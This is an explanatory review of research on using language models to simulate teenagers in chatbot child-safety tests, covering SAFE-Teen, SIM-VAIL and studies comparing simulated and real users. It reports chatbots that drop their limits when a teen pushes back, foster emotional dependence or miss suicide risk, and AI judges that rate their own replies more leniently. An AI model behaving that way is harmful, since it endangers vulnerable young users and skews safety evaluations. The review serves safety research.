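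The children's near-perfect scores should be treated with some caution because the researchers marked the models' answers against children's own interpretations, and focus groups of 24 children in the same age range had helped them understand the expressions. The study also measured understanding, not writing. An adult who misunderstands "let him cook" would probably misuse it, but can leave it out. Testers who write plain English avoid the trainees' "lol" mistake, but they don't find out whether the chatbot recognises distress in a teenager's own words.

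The models' scores are out of date, and even when they were new they may have understated what a chatbot can understand in actual use. Mehta and Giunchiglia gave the models each expression by itself, but teenagers normally use them in sentences. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested newer models on queer slang and found that they could usually work out a word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, even if they couldn't define it alone. They had the most trouble with rare and newly coined words. Context may help less with youth slang, particularly when both the phrase and the sentence around it are ironic.

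A complete imitation of a child takes more than the right slang. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle schoolers tried to pick out computer-generated imitations of themselves and their classmates in a group chat. They improved with practice, as they relied less on wording and more on what they knew about one another. An adult posing as a child on a new account has no such shared history with the chatbot.

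## How well language models imitate children and teenagers

Adults who pose as children tend to exaggerate traits that seem typical of children. Language models do this too, and they also make mistakes that few adults would, such as answering every question in full. A single model often plays every teenager in a test, so its habits affect all the conversations.

### How a model-simulated teen is built

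In the test, one language model plays a teenager and talks to another, the chatbot being tested. The model playing the teenager follows instructions that the chatbot never receives. These normally include a profile (the teenager's age, family and troubles), a goal for the conversation and directions on how to write. Software passes messages between the two models, which take turns writing one message each until the conversation reaches a set length or the simulated teenager leaves.

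ChildSafe, a test that Murali and colleagues published in 2025, uses fairly simple instructions that give the model an age range, a stage of mental development and a vocabulary limit. Simulated children under 12 write run-on sentences with phonetic spelling mistakes and no capitals, while older ones use lower case, "idk" and "u". The instructions for every age include the line "You trust everything it says", which may suit a 6-year-old but is a strange assumption about a 17-year-old.

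The researchers also capped each message at 150 tokens (words or parts of words) for the youngest children and 400 for the oldest. They present this as a limit on how much of the conversation a child can keep track of, but it limits only the length of each message. The model still receives the earlier messages before writing each new one.

Murali and colleagues write, "We do not claim our agents replicate real children," but they report that experts could tell the age groups apart. They also report no significant difference between the agents and children recorded in the CHILDES database in sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity, and they offer this as evidence that the language is plausible. The evidence is weak because a comparison with a small sample can miss a real difference, and because CHILDES contains speech, mostly from children much younger than the teenagers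 in the test.

The printed samples raise another doubt. In all four, someone else asks the kind of question a child would ask, and the simulated child answers it. Asked for help with fractions, the simulated 15- to 17-year-old grumbles but also slips into the assistant's role, writing "im happy to assist" and offering to google the answer.

In 2026, Mock and colleagues gave their model much more material. Clinicians wrote the opening message, the teenager's objective and a series of checkpoints, each with facts to reveal or an aim to pursue. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Terra to play the teenager after clinicians compared its realism with another model's. It wrote each message from the current checkpoint and the chatbot's latest reply. Releasing the facts in stages makes the simulated teenager less likely to tell the whole story at the start.

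Detailed style instructions also help. *Back in Style* (2026) compares simulated users given only a general character type with others whose instructions described each habit. It scores how closely their writing followed the intended pattern, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. GPT-5-mini's score for chat abbreviations rose from 0 with only a character type to 0.84 with detailed instructions, but its score for how often it asked questions was still only 0.19.

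A tester who only asks a model to play "a 14-year-old" may therefore see few of a real 14-year-old's habits. Listing those habits in the prompt will produce more of them, but the list may still reflect an adult's idea of a 14-year-old.

### Generated talk and recorded talk

Language models choose plausible words for a child more easily than they reproduce the way children talk. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) compared recordings of toddlers, older children, school classes and adult friends with 19,000 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote for imaginary children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

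The vocabulary of GPT-4's synthetic dialogues matched that of real ones fairly well. In both, the words became less concrete with age, and by the older ages the synthetic dialogues were about as varied as the real ones. The sentences were very different. Real speakers constantly used fragments, meaning utterances without a full verb phrase, such as "not really" or "the blue one". GPT-4 hardly used them when imitating speakers older than 2, and most of its sentences had at least two clauses.

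| Real speakers and synthetic age | Fragments, real | Fragments, synthetic | Complex sentences, real | Complex sentences, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, age 2 | 46% | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| Children over 3, age 5 | 39% | 5% | 14% | 66% |
| School classes, age 10 | 31% | 2% | 27% | 75% |
| Adults, age 15 | 38% | 1% | 25% | 83% |

The synthetic turns were also too long. The dialogues with a simulated 15-year-old contained at least as many words as the samples of adult conversation, but averaged 13 turns rather than 32. Each synthetic turn was too similar to the one before. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, neighbouring turns scored 0.38 in the dialogues for age 15 and 0.22 between real adults. GPT-4 also tended to copy the sentence structure of the previous turn.

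Suppose a chatbot asks a girl why she skipped lunch. She might type "wasnt hungry" and go back to her chemistry homework. Going by these figures, a model playing her is more likely to answer in a complete sentence, give a reason and stay on the subject of lunch. This gives the chatbot more information than the real girl would.

The comparison is a limited guide to simulated teenagers. The real conversations are speech, which is full of false starts and murmurs of agreement that few people type, so the gap in written chat may be smaller. GPT-4 is an old model, and it wrote both sides of each dialogue, whereas a simulated teenager has to respond to another model's messages. It was told to write dialogues suited to each age rather than messages in the style of a teenager texting.

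The researchers also compared the simulated 15-year-olds with adults, so they did not measure how far GPT-4 was from real 15-year-olds. Still, fragments made up at least 31% of utterances in every real group, from toddlers to adults, so a rate near 1% would be surprising in the speech of real 15-year-olds.

### Children who understand too much

A model can also imitate a child's writing and still understand text as an adult would. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had also taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the pupil might not always answer correctly.

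The pupils used for comparison got 69% of their answers right on average, while the models got 96% to 99%. The models' scores also clustered near the top, whereas the pupils' scores varied widely. Random guessing gave a spread closer to the pupils' than any model did. Writing the instructions in Norwegian didn't fix the mismatch, so the language of the prompt wasn't the cause.

This is one of the few direct comparisons with real children on the same task, though a reading test is very different from confiding in a chatbot. It suggests that a simulated 11-year-old will follow a long, carefully qualified reply that a real one might misread. If a chatbot puts a warning in its fourth paragraph, the simulated child may respond sensibly to it, and the tester won't see what happens when a child misses it.

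The same weakness appears in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils, each with prescribed gaps in knowledge. The researchers chose only conversations in which the simulated pupil departed from its profile at least once, so the sample can't show how often this happens.

### Bullying and distress

Emotional conversations are closer to what child-safety testers need. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares 120 group chats about bullying, written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3, with ten chats from an earlier study. The paper calls the ten chats authentic, but they came from teenagers acting out assigned roles as bullies, victims and supporters, so it compares the models' chats with role-play rather than with real bullying.

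The models reproduced a broad pattern in the teenagers' chats, where bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than victims. But GPT-4o toned down the abuse so much that human raters found no bullying in a third of its excerpts, while Grok-2's bullies swore about four times as much as those in the teenagers' chats.

All three models simplified the victims and their supporters. In the teenagers' chats, 25% of messages from the victim's supporters were defensive or apologetic, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, 81% for Llama 3.3 and 99% for Grok-2. Teenagers on the victim's side joked in about 5% of their messages, while the models' versions almost never did. The models' victims also used "I" and "me" more often than the teenagers' victims did. The models seem to have reduced each role to its most obvious behaviour, much as the police trainees relied on "lol" to portray a 14-year-old girl.

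Testers sometimes use several models to avoid relying on the quirks of one. These results suggest that this would help with some faults, such as swearing, where GPT-4o and Grok-2 erred in opposite directions. It wouldn't help with the lack of jokes, which all three models left out.

Three academics who read excerpts without knowing their source hardly noticed some of these differences. They rated how much each exchange felt like one between teenagers, and Llama 3.3's excerpts averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for those from real teenagers.

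*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for conversations about mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 people, using profiles based on an American health survey, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The researchers then compared the results with transcripts of real counselling sessions.

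Simulated and real people revealed the same amount about themselves, about 9 of 21 personal details. But they revealed different things.

| Detail revealed | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| A current or past mental health condition | 98% | 58% |
| How severe their depression was | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

Real people give away their age and sex in passing, by mentioning a job, a husband or a school. The simulated people talked mostly about their symptoms, even though their instructions were to "treat your personal information as private by default". If simulated teenagers do the same, a chatbot will recognise depression more easily than it would with real teenagers, but will be less able to tell that the user is a child.

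The simulated people's emotions also varied much less, despite instructions to shift mood. The study scores each turn on how calm or agitated its words are, and measures how much that score varies during the conversation. In a random pair of one real and one simulated conversation, the real one would vary more about 96% of the time.

Some of these gaps probably come from how the comparison was made. The real clients were talking to a counsellor, who may have already known their diagnosis or asked about their family. The clients' turns were also shorter, and a score averaged over very few words varies more by chance. But neither point obviously explains why the simulated people were three times as likely to reveal how depressed they were.

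### Simulated users against real ones

Other researchers have compared what happens when people and simulators use the same AI system. The largest of these comparisons are about customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults and 31 simulators play customers, using a set of 165 problems such as changing a flight. Every customer dealt with an AI agent based on GPT-5.2.

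The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers and with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models were easier for the agent to serve than people were. They gave all the relevant details at once, tolerated its mistakes and rarely expressed anger. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were very short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

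Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, which compared how people and simulators asked a chatbot to help plan trips, meals and lessons. People tended to work through the problem step by step, while simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The difference disappeared when the task was choosing gifts.

Simulated users appear to be less realistic for some groups than for others, and this unevenness may make them more harmful. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked through retail problems with an agent based on GPT-4o. At each level of difficulty, the study compared the agent's success rate when helping people with its success rate when helping simulated users. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers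 of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, completing 39% of their tasks against 51%, and a test with only simulated users would have missed this. A model-simulated teen might likewise represent some teenagers much better than others, for example those who write in standard English. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, it was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

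The study closest to a child-safety test is *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which examines how users respond when a chatbot disagrees with them. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, had several models write the user's next message, and compared their messages with what the person had actually written. The study counts any message that disputes the chatbot's statement or insists on the user's position as pushback, so the measure covers more than attempts to get past a refusal.

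| User | Disputed a challenge | Disputed an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people objected more than twice as often when the chatbot challenged them than when it didn't. When GPT-6 Luna played those people, it objected equally often in both cases, because it was reacting mainly to whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real person then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that person, explained why the argument was wrong.

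A simulated teenager that corrects the chatbot's mistakes would have a serious fault. If a boy believes that all his friends secretly hate him and the chatbot agrees that they probably do, a real boy might believe it more strongly. Luna, playing the same boy, might point out that he has no evidence for it and so correct the chatbot's mistake. Testers can order the simulated teenager to resist, as Mock and colleagues did, but then the test no longer shows how often a teenager would resist.

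The participants in both customer-service studies were adults. Huang gives no ages for the ChatGPT users, and none of these studies compared simulators with real children. A customer also knows what he wants and can tell when he has it, which may not be true of an unhappy 14-year-old. The gap between simulated and real users could therefore be quite different for teenagers. Still, the studies show that models differ from real users even in simple conversations about refunds, so testers shouldn't assume a close match in harder ones.

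### Why models make these mistakes

The way companies train chatbots probably explains much of why they imitate people poorly. Companies reward a model for being polite, cooperative and helpful, but playing a sulky teenager requires the opposite. Balog and Bakken cite this training as one reason simulated users fall short, and it is consistent with the politeness and patience seen in the customer-service tests. But it can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues also tested four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or write more like humans, and these resembled people less than most of the ordinary chatbots did.

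The instructions given to the model can also make a simulated teenager less realistic. A simulated teenager with depression has a short profile in which depression is the main fact, and that profile is part of the model's input for every message. Wang, Keedy and colleagues suggest that this is why their simulated people put their symptoms first. A real teenager with depression also has other things to talk about, such as a little brother or a new song. A longer profile with details like these might help, though the model could also recite those.

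Models also learn mainly from written text, where people finish their sentences. Bunzeck and Padovani think GPT-4 used this style more as the imaginary child got older. That would explain why its 2-year-olds used plenty of fragments and its 15-year-olds almost none.

Safety training may also stop a model from voicing some kinds of distress. Companies train models to avoid encouraging self-harm, and a model may apply the same caution when playing a girl who wants to hurt herself. It might refuse, soften her words or make her accept help too readily. The bullying study indirectly supports this, because GPT-4o wrote much milder abuse than the teenagers did. Kazemi and colleagues also report that when a model refused to write a conversation, they repeated the request until they had enough conversations. A tester who does this with self-harm gets only the conversations the model did not refuse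 to write.

None of these studies measured how often a model refuses to play a suicidal teenager. The counselling comparison suggests outright refusal may not be the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 readily portrayed people as depressed and used more negative words than the real clients did, but the emotion it expressed barely rose or fell.

### What newer models do better

Newer models are better at following style instructions. When the instructions in *Back in Style* specified how often to use chat abbreviations, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31, far below the later GPT-5-mini. Some recent models also react more like people when a chatbot disagrees with them. GPT-6.1 Sol and the two larger Claude models all objected more to a challenge than to an endorsement, although they objected too much in general.

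Progress in the customer-service test was uneven. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator matched people, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the score rose from 32 to 47 for style of communication and from 72 to 88 for reactions when things go wrong, but fell from 84 to 77 for how users give out information. Overall, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

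GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than the less capable GPT-4o-mini at imitating a Norwegian pupil's reading, because it answered even more of the questions correctly (97.4%, compared with 95.8%). Balog and Bakken brought the model's results closer to real pupils' by limiting what it could remember. They made it pick out a small number of facts from the text and answer from those alone.

Telling a model about its faults is less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the differences they found, some habits improved but its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Huang showed GPT-6 Luna examples of real people's replies, but it still didn't learn when to object. Its pattern of objections came closer to real users' when it was told to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, though it still disputed challenges that it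 judged to be wrong.

Training a model on real conversations may help it imitate children better than giving it instructions. Bunzeck and Padovani trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a modest number of real dialogues between children and adults. Fragments then made up 39% of its utterances and complex sentences 9%, both within a few points of the figures for real young children. This was a pilot with 250 short dialogues, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the dialogues make sense or suit the child's age. Training a model to imitate teenagers in the same way would require a collection of their real chats, and very few such collections are public.

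## Whether a different user changes what the chatbot does

A police trainee who poses as a 14-year-old girl and types "lol" in every message is doing a bad imitation. The same mistake would spoil a chatbot test only if the chatbot responds differently to girls who type that way. Testers therefore need to know how much each possible mistake in an imitation changes the chatbot's responses.

Suppose that one behaviour, such as arguing with a refusal, raises the chatbot's failure rate by *d* percentage points when everything else stays the same. If a share *a* of simulated teenagers behave that way and a share *b* of real ones do, the test's failure rate is wrong by about

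*d* × (*a* − *b*).

If *d* is 10 points, and half the simulated teenagers argue but only a fifth of real ones do, the test gives a rate 3 points too high. If *d* is zero, the test gives the right rate even if the imitation is bad.

Researchers can get *b* only from real conversations, and they have very few of those. But they can estimate *d* by making a simulated teenager behave in two different ways and comparing the chatbot's answers.

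### How to copy a conversation

Mock and colleagues did this on a large scale in SAFE-Teen. Twelve American clinicians with 2 to 26 years' experience helped design it. They wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a second clinician checked that each sounded realistic.

In each conversation, a language model plays the teenager. Other models check whether the chatbot has asked about something the teenager hasn't shared, suggested outside help or refused a request. When it has, the software copies the conversation up to that point and continues each copy with a different reply.

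| What the chatbot does | How the simulated teenager responds in different copies |
|---|---|
| Asks about something the teenager hasn't shared | Says it plainly, gives only some details, hints at it, or denies it |
| Suggests a helpful step or outside support | Agrees or declines |
| Refuses a request or sets a limit | Accepts, asks again in another way, or applies emotional pressure |

The copies share the same history, so any later difference between them comes from the teenager's new behaviour or from the chatbot's random choice of words. Over thousands of comparisons, the random differences mostly cancel out.

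Combining these responses turned the 106 scenarios into 983 variants. The researchers ran them on 18 chatbots, with and without a teen-aware prompt, which produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each. The conversations yielded 19,254 usable comparisons: 8,148 about disclosure, 4,931 about offers of help and 6,175 about limits.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 then scored the conversations against 22 criteria, ignoring any that didn't apply. Fourteen criteria cover acute dangers such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders. Six cover medical advice and therapy, and two cover romance and emotional dependence. Each criterion was rated pass or fail, and some also allowed a partial rating.

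### What the failure rates mean

The teen-aware prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of about nine variants, so neither figure is the share of conversations that went wrong. A real teenager has only one of those conversations. If each of nine variants had an independent 6% chance of failure, 43% of scenarios would contain at least one failure.

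The rates for individual conversations are lower. When the chatbot offered help and the teenager accepted it, 19.9% of ratings were failures without the prompt and 12.7% with it.

The prompt told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17. Its instructions included encouraging support from trusted people, avoiding romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and refusing harmful requests. Every chatbot failed less often with the prompt, but the improvement varied by subject.

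| Subject | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Acute danger | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical advice and therapy | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Romance and emotional dependence | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All | 43.3% | 24.9% |

Failures fell most on emotional dependence, which the prompt explicitly discouraged. They dropped from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved answers earned only a partial rating, and full passes rose from about 4% to 18%. Chatbots with the prompt still failed the criteria on diagnosing physical and mental illness 66% and 60% of the time, respectively. They missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, the same rate as without it. This pattern suggests that the prompt's instructions changed the answers more than the user's age did, though the study didn't test the two separately.

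For a tester, leaving out the prompt may therefore be a worse mistake than writing a clumsy persona. When the chatbot offered help, the failure rate was 7 points lower with the prompt than without it if the teenager accepted, and 11 points lower if the teenager declined. Without the prompt, the rate was only about 4 points higher when the teenager declined than when the teenager accepted, and with the prompt it was 0.2 points higher.

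The prompt can also change which chatbot looks safer. These four examples combine the results for all three subjects.

| Chatbot | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, on a high reasoning setting | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.2% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 52.0% | 40.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol is far ahead of Muse Spark without the prompt, but with it Muse Spark has a lead too small to rely on. Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3 look equally bad without the prompt but are 18 points apart with it. A ranking from a test that omits the prompt may therefore be of little use to a parent whose child has a teen account.

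Neither condition exactly reproduces a product that teenagers use. Consumer chatbots normally have some hidden instructions, so the condition with no prompt is artificial. Companies keep many of their teen-aware prompts secret, so the researchers wrote one based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18 and gave it to every company's chatbot.

### Pushing back and turning down help

In one published conversation, a simulated 16-year-old asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether nightmares about a violent aunt mean they have post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude, which had no teen-aware prompt, answers that nobody could diagnose this from a chat. The teenager complains of being sent away and keeps asking. In its seventh reply, Claude says the disorder, or something very close to it, is likely. A teenager who stopped asking after the first refusal would not have received that answer.

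Mock and colleagues compared teenagers who accepted a limit with teenagers who pushed back, and teenagers who accepted help with teenagers who declined it.

| Behaviour | Type of failure | Increase without the prompt | Increase with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing back | Help with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Pushing back | Diagnosing mental illness | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
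| Pushing back | Advice on medication | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Pushing back | Emotional dependence | 8.8 points | Not given |
| Pushing back | Diagnosing physical illness | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Declining help | Emotional dependence | 17.6 points | 1.6 points |

Without the prompt, more than 80% of the chatbots failed more often on substance misuse, mental health diagnosis and medication when the user pushed back. When the user declined help, 17 of the 18 chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence.

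These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a persona's unrealistic behaviour could distort a result. In Huang's study of ChatGPT users, real people disputed a challenge 20.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing those people did so 50% of the time. If simulated teenagers exaggerated their pushback against refusals by as much, a test without the prompt would overstate the rate of mental health diagnoses by about 3.5 points (11.8 × 0.295). A tester who always pushed back would overstate it by about 9.4 points. Companies are right that persistence inflates failure rates, but chatbots failed 19.9% of the criteria even when the teenager accepted help.

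Errors in how often a simulated teenager declines help could matter more. Language models tend to play cooperative, patient users, so simulated teenagers may decline help too rarely and make a chatbot look too safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of simulated teenagers decline help but 60% of real ones would. A test without the prompt would then understate emotional-dependence failures by 7 points (17.6 × 0.4). With the prompt, the error would be only 0.6 points. How carefully testers need to imitate a teenager therefore depends partly on the chatbot's instructions.

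Some models write out their reasoning before replying, and this saved reasoning suggests why a teenager's refusal of help affects the replies. In 6% of the cases examined, the reasoning identified a risk but included a decision to skip or delay something the criterion required, and 68% of the resulting replies failed. The reason given was almost always that the teenager had refused. One chatbot wrote, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it". A considerate friend might also hold back, but doing so here leaves the teenager relying on the chatbot.

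All the comparisons involving pushback began with a refusal or limit. They show how well chatbots keep their limits under pressure, but not how chatbots behave when they never set any. For example, a chatbot that gives a diagnosis as soon as a teenager asks contributes nothing to the 11.8 points.

### Holding back information

The chatbots' responses depended less on how much the simulated teenager disclosed than on whether the teenager pushed back or declined help. This seems to contradict the psychiatrists' worry that chatbots handle plain statements well but miss hints.

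But the comparison only partly tested that worry. It usually began after the chatbot had asked about the missing information, whereas a chatbot that misses a hint may never ask. When the chatbot didn't ask, the simulated teenager raised the subject later, which a real teenager might not do. The copies also shared an opening message, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot would respond if one girl began with a plain statement and another with a hint.

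The finding also covers only five criteria, apparently the same five as in the table above. They concern things the chatbot shouldn't do, such as giving a diagnosis. A teenager who says less gives the chatbot less to diagnose, but may also make a danger easier to miss, and the finding doesn't show how large that second effect is.

Disclosure did affect how often the chatbots treated a warning sign as a safety concern in their saved reasoning. They did so 89% of the time after the teenager had disclosed the sign fully, 79% after a partial disclosure, and 69% when the sign was in the opening message. The chatbots rarely left these signs out of their reasoning, but often mentioned them without connecting them to a risk.

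Noticing a risk was often not enough to prevent a failure.

| What the reasoning did | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the risk | 66% |
| Noticed it but did not plan every required action | 58% |
| Noticed it and planned every required action | 14% |

This may be one reason disclosure had a modest effect. A plainer statement helps the chatbot notice a problem, but the chatbot must also act on it. The table can't prove this, since the risks that chatbots noticed may have been easier to handle. Also, another model labelled the reasoning, and the saved reasoning may omit part of what influenced the reply.

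So it would be risky to conclude from SAFE-Teen that testers can ignore how teenagers hint. Even if hinting has little effect on whether a chatbot gives a diagnosis, it may greatly affect whether the chatbot recognises danger.

### Every teenager was simulated

All of these comparisons are between simulated teenagers. They show that changing the user can change the chatbot's answers, but they can't show how much the results would differ with real teenagers.

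Mock and colleagues varied only three kinds of behaviour. Models also imitate people badly in other ways, such as by writing full sentences, putting symptoms first and rarely joking. SAFE-Teen gives no estimate of *d* for any of these. GPT-5.6 Terra played every teenager, so all the copies share its habits, and comparing the copies can't reveal the effect of those habits.

A real teenager may also differ from a simulated one in many ways at once. A boy who declines help might make a joke, change the subject and return the next day. Their effects on the chatbot might add up, cancel out or produce something that none of these behaviors would cause alone. The formula for the error assumes that a real teenager's pushback has the same effect as a simulated one's, but it might be briefer, ruder or much more persuasive.

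### How well the scoring matched clinicians' judgments

Before the main test, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and three of them independently judged each one. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched that majority 91% of the time. That match rate is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those judgments were that a criterion didn't apply.

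A stricter measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude and the clinician majority both rated the reply itself in only 58 judgments, and alpha for those was 0.66. Among the three clinicians, alpha was 0.55 over all the judgments. They disagreed, for example, about when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking might introduce a new worry. Part of Claude's disagreement with them therefore reflects the difficulty of the judgment.

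Scoring errors matter less when comparing copies than when estimating an overall failure rate, provided the scorer makes errors at the same rates in both copies. If a scorer catches 80% of real failures and wrongly marks 5% of acceptable replies as failures, a true difference of 12 points appears as 9 points (12 × 0.75). The effect looks smaller than it is but stays in the same direction. This wouldn't hold if a pleading teenager made the scorer judge the chatbot more harshly or more leniently.

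Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the 18 chatbots it scored, which could affect the rankings. The *Peer Review File* for SIM-VAIL, another study with simulated users, reports a test in which four models scored conversations that included their own. On a scale of 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the models rated their own replies 0.9 points lower on average than the other three did. The difference was 1.76 for Grok 4 but only 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so SAFE-Teen's scores for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may be only slightly too favorable.

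### The user's problem and purpose

SIM-VAIL examines who the user is and what they want, whereas pushback and disclosure concern how a user behaves. The original version of the study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six purposes to make 30 simulated users. It ran each user three times with each of nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The study didn't present the users as minors.

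The chatbots' replies were most concerning with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and least concerning with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Replies were also worse when users wanted the chatbot to glorify an extreme state or become emotionally close to them than when they wanted relief from a fear.

The effect of a user's condition also depended on what the user wanted from the chatbot. Users with OCD generally received safer replies, but not when they sought emotional closeness or approval for a risky action. Depression was a particular problem when the user wanted the chatbot to romanticise it. So a test could include a realistic number of depressed teenagers and still give a misleading rate if they all wanted the same thing.

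The *Peer Review File* describes an experiment on single messages that was added to the published version. In just over 500 conversations, the researchers found the chatbot's first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They rewrote the user's message just before it so that the user seemed less certain, more open to help and less insistent on agreement. The chatbot then gave new replies to both the original and the rewritten message. Its replies to the rewritten message were reliably less concerning. Because the original message also got a new reply, the improvement can't come just from replacing an unusually bad one.

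This is good evidence that one message can change what a chatbot does next. But the rewriting changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them a tester most needs to get right.

Early differences can also persist. When the researchers replaced one of the chatbot's concerning replies with a safer one, its next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and its fifth was still 0.42 points lower. So any feature of a persona that alters one reply might affect the rest of the conversation.

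The simulated users also had instructions to keep pressing for what they wanted. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, therefore warns against using the results to estimate how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use.

### What the company knows besides the words

SAFE-Teen and SIM-VAIL both sent messages through APIs, in isolated conversations with no account history. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers accept that this leaves out a product's hidden instructions, extra safety systems and memory of the user, all of which a real teenager's chatbot may have.

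ChatGPT has had a separate teen version since August 2026, so its behavior can depend a lot on the account. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes different model instructions for adults and teenagers. Under the adult instructions, the model balances safety and helpfulness with the user's freedom to choose. The teen instructions add protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek support offline.

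OpenAI says its age estimate can move an account into the teen version even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth and has used the adult version before. The owner can leave the teen version by proving their age with a selfie or identity document, after which OpenAI stops estimating it. The company acknowledges that its estimates are "not perfect".

Several children could therefore type the same sentence into ChatGPT and be in quite different situations.

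| The child's account | What the child gets | What a new test account may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a true age and has a linked parent | Teen version and possible alerts to the parent | Weeks of earlier conversations |
| Gives a true age but has no linked parent | Teen version without alerts to a parent | Earlier conversations |
| Gives an adult age that the estimate has not corrected | Adult version | The adult version itself, if the tester registers as a child |
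| Gives an adult age that the estimate has corrected | Teen version from then on | The earlier period in the adult version |

The entry on alerts is based on the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which says that parents must create an account and link it to their child's.

A tester who registers as a 13-year-old is imitating a child who gives their real age. Some children presumably lie about their age, and others use a parent's account. People outside the companies can't easily count these children. Each could receive answers intended for an adult, so tests on teen accounts may make ChatGPT look safer for children than it is. Claude has no teen version, so any child who uses it could receive answers intended for an adult.

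SAFE-Teen gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If its rates with and without the prompt represented teen and adult accounts respectively, and a third of young users had adult accounts, the overall rate would be 31.0% instead of 24.9%. Real adult accounts have their own safeguards, so the true effect could be much smaller.

In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes how the Youth AI Safety Institute, where he works, tried to trigger the age estimate on the adult accounts that never switched to the teen version. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned things like starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, before saying outright that they were 13.

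But the testers were adults, so the system's age estimate was correct. A real 13-year-old who used ChatGPT after school for six months would give the system different signals and might produce a different result. The test is strong evidence that saying "I'm 13" doesn't quickly switch on the teen version, but weaker evidence that the system fails to recognise real children.

The teen version was also not safer in every way. Fowler reports that in the institute's before-and-after tests, after the launch ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinicians thought a crisis resource was needed, it named a hotline in 23% of replies, down from 33%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. A company's real teen version can therefore behave quite differently from a chatbot with a researcher's teen-aware prompt.

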